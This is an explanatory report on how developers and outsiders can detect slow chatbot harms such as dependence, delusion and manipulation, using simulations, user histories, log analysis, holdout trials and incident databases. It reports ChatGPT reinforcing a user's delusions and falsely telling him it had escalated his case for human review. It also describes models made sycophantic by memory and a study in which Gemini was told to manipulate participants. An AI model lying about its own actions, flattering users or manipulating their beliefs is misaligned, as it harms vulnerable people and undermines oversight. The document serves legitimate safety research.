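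This work covers acute danger, not slow dependence. OpenAI says the method could be extended to biology and cyber safety. The man with the companion chatbot never writes anything that would prompt a safety summary. A similar summary could record that he had turned down another invitation, and testers could check whether the chatbot responded to the pattern of refusals. But the company would be keeping a record of his social life, which he might reasonably resent.

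The length of a transcript also doesn't show how long a period it covers. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The first may be curious about the subject, while the second may be getting ill. The two transcripts could be equally long, and language models are poor at keeping track of the time between messages. Testers therefore need to date their test conversations and vary the gaps between messages.

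*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length using real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their use of chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, had newer models answer each of the user's messages, and had another model judge the answers. When the researchers also supplied the 350 messages that came before a stretch, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

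All the newer models produced fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots had, but part of that improvement comes from the researchers choosing passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts.

A more basic limit of the replay method is that the test returns to the original transcript after each new reply, so testers can't learn how the user would have responded to a better answer. To learn that, they need someone who can respond to the new replies.

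### A model that plays the user

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a test works. One model plays the user, following instructions about the scenario and how to behave. The model under test replies, and the two continue for five exchanges. Three other models then label each reply for humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of them find it.

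The researchers ran 960 conversations with each of four models. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a single-message test would have missed them.

Several newer benchmarks apply this approach to delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has 16 cases of 12 turns each, and its graders score whether the model confirms a delusion, helps with a harmful plan or intervenes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases each simulated user on a real person's Reddit posts and follows the conversation for 34 turns to see whether delusional language increases.

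Other tests come closer to the companion case. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) rates chatbots for dependence risk, including replies such as "I won't leave you" and attempts to replace real-world support. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulated user trained on real users' messages. A hidden rule determines when this user confides in the chatbot. The benchmark scores warmth and substance separately, because a single empathy score would reward sycophancy.

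The broadest of these tests is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tested ten models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. Some of its 809 measures cover learning, where completing a student's task without any teaching counts as harmful. The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. The scenarios were designed to put pressure on the models, so these rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

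Grading is another source of error. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge. The judge in *DelusionEval* matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Some replies are hard for anyone to classify. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one human grader noted that a reply had both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

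Dependence is even harder to grade from a transcript. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that turning to an AI for comfort is not a problem in itself, and reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. These are changes in a person, and six turns of conversation can give at most a hint of them.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

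*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the AI agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

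*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in 1,000 real chatbot conversations recreated with simulated users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also tended to express more joy, give more positive feedback and reveal more about their lives.

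This openness matters for tests of dependence. A simulated lonely person may well announce that he has stopped seeing his friends. A chatbot that responds well to that obvious cue could still notice nothing about the man in the companion case, who talks about his dinner and his day at work. Both comparisons involved practical tasks, though, so the gap could be larger or smaller in conversations about feelings.

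Some researchers ask clinicians to check the simulations. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios and judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic, without knowing which simulator had produced each conversation. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients for 15 minutes each and rated them. But *VERA-MH* (2026) warns that such ratings lack a clear standard of realism. Clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, where people are usually much less direct than they are with a chatbot.

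Simulating months of use is harder than simulating an evening. According to Mitchell and colleagues, simulated users drift into unrealistic situations as the period lengthens, and developers struggle to keep them consistent as their lives change. A simulation also cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the simulator's training data.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Developers can avoid these problems by testing people. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), a study of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, personal finance and health.

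Participants first gave their view on a question, such as which of two invented supplements they preferred. They then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one side. The model always had a hidden goal of moving people towards a particular view. There were two AI groups, and the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with one and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

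The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, which they consider wrong even if it fails. They measured it by counting replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. They measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for it.

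In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The table lists the main statistically significant differences in outcomes.

| Subject | AI compared with cards | Instructed to manipulate compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and led more people to sign a petition | No difference |
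| Finance | Both AI versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more beliefs, but no difference on the other two |
| Health | The goal-only version strengthened fewer beliefs | Reversed more beliefs |

The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict changes in belief or behaviour. In public policy, more than three times as many replies contained cues in one group as in the other, but there was no detectable difference in results. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on outsiders with more. These correlations are exploratory because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Ordinary argument may also have accounted for much of the persuasion in both groups, and the outcome measures do not separate its effects from those of manipulation.

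A tester who only counted manipulative cues would have ranked the two versions correctly on process harm but learned little about outcomes. Testing in only one country would also have been misleading, because 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US showed significant differences. In the researchers' simulated conversations, the model used more manipulative cues than it did with real people, so simulated users can make a model look worse as well as better.

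Some of the results had already appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, so a developer can gather evidence from thousands of people as part of a release. This is feasible when an effect shows up within one conversation. The study did not follow people over weeks, and it did not cover companionship or mental health.

### Auditing with users' own histories

A chatbot that remembers its users may treat each of them differently, and testers using an account with no history cannot see this. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that users should help define and report harm as they use a system. Their judgements can change, so someone who at first enjoys food suggestions based on their culture may later see them as stereotyping.

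Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, show how an audit can use real user histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a research chatbot for everyday questions. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without each student's history. Adding a short memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *PersistBench* (2026) also found that sycophancy fell in all five models it checked when the testers removed the models' memories of the user.

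A developer could run such an audit in days, because the histories already exist. It would show how a new model treats people with existing histories, but not how the model would affect them over the next two weeks. Jain and colleagues' sample was also small, and newer models have since replaced the ones they studied.

Using histories also puts privacy at risk, because they contain details of people's private lives. Moore and colleagues did not release their longest transcripts because they could not reliably remove identifying details. Cha warns that this kind of auditing can place most of the work and the loss of privacy on marginalised users. Cha also limits the argument to harms that people can recognise and report. The students might have noticed being stereotyped, but a user who mistakes flattery for objective advice would not know to report it.

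### Early access and staged release

Opt-in early access lets volunteers use a model for their own purposes for weeks before the launch, as OpenAI planned with its "alpha" phase. If every volunteer gets the new model, however, the company collects opinions but has no comparison group. If it instead gave the new version to a randomly chosen half, a few thousand volunteers would be enough to detect a small change in loneliness. The result would apply to people who sign up for early versions of chatbots, but it might not hold for other users, who may be more or less vulnerable.

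In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small share of its users and expands only if the results are acceptable. Even 1% of a large company's users is enough people for a big trial, so the difficulty is running the trial for long enough. A company that moves from 1% to everyone in a week can find outages and rude replies, but not a dependence that takes five months to develop.

Srivastava includes a "Restrict" decision that could govern such a stage. It lets a system operate while evidence is incomplete, provided that a named person authorises limits on its scope, the number of people exposed, the duration and the population. If the evidence on a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, Srivastava also requires the company to have a tested safeguard that stops the harm from reaching people. Giving a dangerous product to only 1% of users reduces the number of people harmed,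 but not the risk to each of those users.

Srivastava also wants evidence to expire when the system changes in ways that affect what the evidence shows. A major model update could therefore invalidate five months of evidence from a slow trial just as it arrives. Srivastava's rules do not track minor changes that add up, so the framework advises companies to set a limit on cumulative change. Such a limit could catch a chatbot that became slightly more flattering with each of five updates.

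### A simulated user cannot become lonely

Simulated conversations, like the release tests described earlier, measure only the model's behaviour. Linking that behaviour to loneliness, lost skill or dependence requires evidence from people.

Researchers have begun to test whether what benchmarks measure predicts effects on people, with mixed results. To check their benchmark, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few humanlike behaviours. People rated the version with many as more human, by 4.0 to 3.25 on a 5-point scale, so the benchmark does predict how human a chatbot seems. That result does not show whether seeming human harms anyone. In the DeepMind study, the number of manipulative cues did not reliably predict what people believed or did. In the month-long British trial, warmer chatbots left people sadder at parting but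 no worse off in emotional or social health, so a benchmark for warmth would have predicted only the first outcome.

A developer could use this kind of evidence to check whether a cheaper, simulated test predicts users' loneliness. It would run one long randomised trial of model versions with widely different scores on the test, and compare the scores with how lonely users became. If the scores predicted loneliness, the developer could use the simulated test on later models and repeat the trial after a major change, such as adding memory. The link might weaken once developers began training models to do well on the test, which is another reason to repeat the trial.

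Simulations are still necessary for testing some dangers. No ethics board would let researchers expose suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the stakes low in their experiments. In such simulations, a reply that any clinician would call dangerous is reason enough to hold back a model without proof of injury.

### Would longer tests delay useful products?

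Delaying a release also harms people. If OpenAI had held back its May 2026 improvements for five months to check for dependence, people in crisis would have spent those months with a model that handled long conversations less safely. A tutor that helps students learn, or an assistant that makes fewer medical errors, does no good until it is approved.

The amount of evidence required before release should depend on the use for which a system is offered, as Li and colleagues also propose. Srivastava proposes that companies assess a system's purpose, exposure and possible consequences before testing begins, and use that assessment to decide how deeply to test. The table shows one way to apply this to chatbots.

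| Product on offer | Evidence before general release | What could begin sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A translation tool for single documents | Ordinary tests of accuracy and safety | Full release |
| A general assistant with memory | Long simulated conversations and an audit with real histories | Release with memory switched off |
| A mathematics tutor | A randomised trial with a test taken without the tutor | Use in a few volunteer schools |
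| A companion for daily emotional support | A randomised trial lasting several months | Opt-in access for a limited number of adults, with regular check-ins |

Under this approach, a crisis fix could be released immediately, because it changes how the model responds to danger and gives people no new reason to spend their evenings with it. The companion would have the longest delay before release, and most other products would have almost none.

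The weak point is classifying the product. A company could avoid the longest trial by calling its AI companion a general assistant, and people can turn a general assistant into a companion without the company's help. The required evidence would therefore have to depend on how people use a product, even when the company advertises it for something else.

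## What can a company detect in its own records after release?

After release, a company's records show how people use its chatbot, including whether they use a general assistant as a companion. The records contain what millions of people typed, when they typed it and what the chatbot replied. Staff could not read it all, and most users would not want them to, so companies have begun using AI models to read the records.

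### How a model reads a million conversations

The largest published example is the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at Anthropic. The study used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing staff what individual users wrote.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several written scales.

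Because ratings show only how common a pattern is, Opus also wrote a short description of the behaviour it had found. Software turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar descriptions. A model then summarised each group, using illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words. A researcher could learn, without reading any one person's messages, that some people have Claude write all their romantic messages and even decide which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

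More than 95% of Opus's ratings on a test set were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation can lead people to act against their own interests or values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her boyfriend, who has started coming home late.

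- Reality distortion gives her a false belief, as when the chatbot confirms on no real evidence that he is having an affair.
- Value judgement distortion replaces her moral judgement with the chatbot's, as when it declares him toxic and she accepts the verdict without asking what matters to her.
- Action distortion hands over a decision or act that should express her values, as when she sends a break-up message that the chatbot wrote and that she would not have written.

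A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what happened after the conversation, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to lead to a distortion. They counted a distortion as actual only if the transcript contained a sign of it, such as regret over a message already sent or an action based on a false belief.

The last column below applies the rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration.

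| Finding | Share of conversations | At 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Actual value judgement distortion | None detected | – |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |

The researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the cases counted in the 0.048 figure are not a subset of those counted in the 0.076 figure. Dividing the first by the second therefore doesn't show that 63% of severe cases end in harm. Both figures also count conversations, and one person in a long delusion could account for dozens of them.

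Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. Most users with an actual reality distortion still believed it when the conversation ended. But the rates could also be too high, because Opus can misread jokes or fiction. The published margins of error reflect only sampling error.

The study's main measures would miss the man with the companion chatbot, because his beliefs are accurate and he still makes his own moral judgements and decisions. He might register on two other scales, attachment and reliance, which the researchers treat as factors that make distortion more likely. Even on those scales, one evening's conversation would probably look mild, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not see one person's use grow from month to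 month. Their scheme also doesn't count loss of skill as a distortion unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

A company could detect part of the man's change without reading what he wrote, by comparing his nightly hours of use in the fifth month with those in the first. But someone who had started writing a novel could show the same increase, so the company would have to ask him about his friends and his sleep to tell the difference.

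### Why did the rate rise over a year?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

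A change in the model alone probably does not explain the rise, which began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Such a change should produce a sudden step, but the rate rose gradually over several months. People also talked more about relationships, health and other high-risk subjects, but this can explain at most part of the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it.

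Better models could even raise the rate without any change in harm. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation. If 300 of them are complaining about a technical failure and 40 had a conversation with potential for distortion, the rate is 4%. If a new model prevents 200 of the failures and those users stop submitting ratings, the same 40 cases make up 5% of the remaining 800. Sharma and colleagues could not choose between these explanations, and studying the same records further would not settle the question.

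Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to those with actual reality distortion. They rated conversations with actual action or value judgement distortion well below average, as expected, since the researchers identified those cases partly by regret. Users therefore gave low ratings when they had noticed the harm and high ratings when they hadn't. A company that looked for problems only in its thumbs-down ratings would miss most of the false beliefs.

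The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would discourage such replies. They used a model that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite distortion. This did not much change the rate of distorting replies.

AI judges can find some problems that users miss and therefore don't report. OpenAI's alignment blog describes judges that review millions of conversations, quote evidence of each problem and estimate its effect on the user. Some of the problems appeared to be imperceptible to users, so nobody in those conversations could confirm that the judges were right.

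### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published its own estimates for both users and messages in October 2025. Platformer converted the shares of users into the numbers of people in the last column, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
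| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the share of messages includes implicit signs but the share of users counts only explicit ones, so the two figures measure slightly different things. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

None of the figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused, since OpenAI has no comparison group. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring an effect of the product.

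OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such figures a great deal, because the cases are so rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and that an automatic rater finds 90% of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, that adds 999 false alarms. Only 39% of the flagged users would then be real cases, and the raw rate would be 0.16% instead of the true 0.07%.

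An analyst who knows how often the rater errs can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases found − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, (0.001629 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives the right answer, 0.0007, or 0.07%. But if the analyst believes the false alarm rate is 0.0012 instead of 0.001, the estimate falls by about a third, to 0.048%. To measure a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, people would have to check about 96,000 ordinary conversations by hand.

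OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions, according to *AI Psychosis*, an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer (not the benchmark of the same name). Even members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing did not know how it had arrived at the psychosis figure. OpenAI told the newspaper that the estimates could change significantly as it learned more.

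Newer figures are hard to find. In August 2026, ten months later, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was still citing the 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning. Quarterly estimates made with a fixed method would be more useful than a single estimate, since they could show whether the rate was rising or falling even if the level was wrong. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. It could make them comparable by running the old tool alongside the new one for a while.

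### When nobody acts on the evidence

A company can have evidence of harm in its records and not look for it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times.

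Allan Brooks's experience that May shows how a warning can go unanswered even when a user reports it directly. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness and that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the more than one million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission.

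*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had alerted OpenAI and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "severe psychological impact". After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He wrote again, asking for the case to go to the safety or legal team, and received a general message about AI errors that suggested using the thumbs-down button, and a third attempt was no more successful.

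Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that it is unclear whether the company was running such tools on conversations at the time, so this does not prove that OpenAI saw the flags and ignored them. The support emails are firmer evidence of a failure to respond, but they concern a single extreme case. Adler also acknowledges that OpenAI receives a huge number of messages and that many support staff are not trained to help users in crisis.

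OpenAI's own researchers had trouble getting a response too. After the company's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and insufficiently rigorous. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of serious harm to some users, according to the same New York Times investigation, which the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* also excerpts. The colleagues' doubts were partly justified, since the trial could not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. But a reminder to take a break is a minor change and easy to withdraw, so it should have required less evidence than removing a feature.

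By October 2025, OpenAI had added break reminders, widened access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It later added safety summaries that carry warnings between conversations. A spokesperson told The Observer that the company trains its models to "recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide users toward real-world support".

Human review still has the least capacity of any part of the system. In 2025 OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

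That is unsurprising, because if a person spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers for that group alone. Most responses will therefore have to be automatic, and those can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of one such failure in October 2026.

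A company can also learn of harms from user reports, but these may work no better now than they did for Brooks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an account for an invented 13-year-old girl to report harmful replies through OpenAI's reporting form for the European Union. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, with all the reports coming from one account, and OpenAI could have read reports without answering them.

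### Keeping some users on the old version

Logs don't record what would have happened to the same people without the product, which is why Anthropic's researchers could not explain their rising rate. Anthropic could have investigated the cause with a holdout group, by keeping a random 1% of users on an older Claude model through the summer of 2025. The rate would have risen equally in both groups if users were changing, and faster in the main group if the new models were responsible.

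Google used long experiments to study how people learn to ignore advertisements. Extra ads on a search page immediately bring in more clicks, but people who keep seeing poor ads may stop looking at any ads. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the effect of the page from the change in the person. Two groups saw different ads for a long period, then both saw the same ads. Because the pages were now identical, any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. For example, if the group that had seen extra ads then clicked on 2.8% of ads and the other group on 3.0%, the earlier months of extra ads had lowered the click rate by 0.2 percentage points.

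Google also used a version of the test that does not require waiting until the test ends. Each day, a fresh set of users sees the new page for that day only, and analysts compare them with users who have seen it for months. The results showed that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before, and Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

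In a long experiment that its analysts described in 2022, Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications than usual. These users visited less often at first, but over about a year their visits recovered and then exceeded those of the comparison group. A team that had looked only at the first few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

In both cases, what annoyed users eventually reduced their clicks and visits, so a company that tracked these measures for long enough could find the problem. A user who depends on a chatbot keeps coming back, so visit counts wouldn't reveal the harm. A holdout test for a chatbot therefore also needs to measure outcomes in users' lives.

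### A holdout test for a chatbot feature

Suppose a company wants to add an evening check-in to its companion chatbot, so that the chatbot sends the first message each night. The man in the new city would probably enjoy it. The plan below is one way to find out how it would affect people like him over a year.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Groups | 25,000 consenting adults with the check-in and 25,000 without it, assigned by chance |
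| Duration | Twelve months, then two months with no check-ins for anyone |
| Main outcome | Loneliness, from a survey at the start and every three months |
| Other outcomes | Sleep and evenings spent with other people, from the survey; hours of use, from the logs |
| Unaided tests | One week in month six and the final two months, when nobody gets check-ins |
| Stopping rule | End the feature if loneliness is significantly worse at any of the four quarterly surveys |
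| Launch rule | Release it only if the results rule out a worsening of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) or more |

The group size depends on the smallest change worth detecting. By the formula given earlier, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group, and checking the results four times raises this to about 7,500. If only a third of participants answer the last survey, a group of 25,000 would yield about 8,300 responses. The whole test would involve fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

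To limit the bias from dropouts, the company should contact people who have deleted the app and pay a random sample of those who do not answer to complete the survey by phone.

The unaided tests use Google's method of giving both groups the same product. The week in month six would show whether people miss the messages, sleep worse or call a friend instead, and the final two months would show whether any loss lasts. Because withdrawal could distress the most attached users, the company should announce both periods in advance and offer support.

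Other updates can continue during the year as long as both groups receive them.

The company has to set the stopping rule before the first results arrive. An analyst who tests a harmless feature four times at the usual 5% level has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 1.8% level each time brings the overall risk back to 5%. A fixed rule also makes it harder for managers to let a test with worrying results run another quarter because use is up. If suicidal conversations increase in the check-in group, an independent board should be able to stop the test without waiting for statistical significance.

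A test like this can show the effect of one feature, but not whether having a companion chatbot at all is good for people, since both groups have one. A company that adds dozens of features a year could run such a test only for the features most likely to do harm.

### Privacy and self-interest

To detect more harms, a company usually has to know more about its users. A record that follows one person across months also documents that person's state of mind. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy but removes the evidence of a trend. Even when automatic raters review conversations, people have to check the raters' work. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

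A company that never examines its conversation records protects users' privacy, but it may also miss people who badly need someone to notice them. Michigan Public describes the death of a young woman named Rottenberg, whose family learned only months later, from her laptop, that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. The conversation ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A reasonable compromise is to let software track hours of use and warning signs over time, store the results separately from users' names, and have a person read the text only with consent or when a life may be at risk.

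A company that analyses its own logs also decides what counts as harm, which periods to examine and whether to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both released unflattering figures about themselves, and Sharma and colleagues shared their rating instructions so that other companies could apply the same scales. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the analysis on the same conversations, and a company that found something worse could choose not to publish it. If a company publicly registered its plan before starting a holdout test, outsiders would at least know when a result was missing.

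## What can people outside the company detect?

Without a company's help, outsiders cannot put its users in a holdout group or read its logs. They have to work from news stories, complaints, surveys, medical records and chat histories that users hand over. Most of these sources reveal sudden harms better than slow ones.

### How a case gets into an incident database

The AI Incident Database collects news articles that people submit and combines those about the same event into a single incident (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). A case therefore gets in only if someone connects the harm to AI, a journalist reports it and somebody submits the article. If one harm in ten made it through each step, the database would contain one in a thousand. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of what people experience.

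Some harms pass these steps far more easily than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from a monitor that gathers AI news for the OECD, an intergovernmental body. It defines an incident as "a discrete event or episode" that credible reporting has made public. The companion case would not qualify because it contains no such event.

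A gradual harm can still be recorded as an incident if it ends in an event. In one of the study's cases, a 14-year-old talked to a Character.AI persona for months and died by suicide in 2024. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as loss of life because they classify harms by the reported outcome. A lawsuit or a regulator's action can also serve as the event, which may be why 79 incidents involve addiction or compulsive use.

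Overreliance or misleading human-like design was the primary failure in 146 incidents (11%), 49 of which involved psychological harm to a child. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence goes underreported because it develops in private, so the higher count for sexualisation, 316 incidents, does not show that it harms more children than dependence does. Two harms in their scheme, desensitisation and loss of creativity, had no incidents, but this is poor evidence that they are rare because neither usually produces an event to report.

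The figure of 146 is also uncertain. Coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. They also borrow the term "failure mode" from safety engineering, where it means a departure from intended function. An AI companion that seems human and keeps a teenager talking may be working as its makers intended, so the 146 cases probably include both malfunctions and harms from systems that worked as designed.

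Incident databases can still show that a harm can happen and how it unfolds, and testers can simulate well-documented cases. Changes in the mix of cases are informative too. Booth reports that incidents involving people's interaction with computers, including delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025 while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. A general increase in news about AI would not explain these opposite trends, although journalists may have moved from one subject to another.

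### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures cited by Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why such a rise does not show that AI has become more dangerous. A count depends on three quantities:

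reports = people exposed × rate of harm × share of harms reported

If a system has a million users and harms one in 1,000 of them, and one in ten harms is reported, a database would record 100 cases. Doubling the number of users, the harm rate or the reporting rate would raise the count to 200.

Self-driving cars are a rare exception because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and also records the miles driven, so people outside the company can calculate collisions per mile. The AI Incident Database alone would be a poor substitute. In more than ten years it recorded 75 incidents involving these cars, with an average delay of 170 days, and it recorded none in 57% of months.

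Hours of use would be the natural equivalent of miles for a chatbot, but companies hold those figures. Surveys are a rough alternative. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of under-18s and 22% of adults have used chatbots for mental health advice. These percentages don't distinguish someone who asked one question from someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night.

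### Copying the system for medicines

Adverse-event reporting collects accounts of suspected harm without relying on journalists. A doctor, patient or manufacturer sends a regulator a short report that names the medicine, describes what happened and gives the dates. They do not have to prove that the medicine was responsible. Analysts pool the reports and look for symptoms that appear with one product more often than expected. The US system for vaccines, VAERS, works this way.

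*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes something similar for AI. People would report problems with a particular system, such as ChatGPT or a tool that writes up doctors' appointments. The organisation running the scheme would combine the reports over time to evaluate that system, and would commit to acting on certain findings, for example by investigating further or returning to an earlier model. That organisation could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

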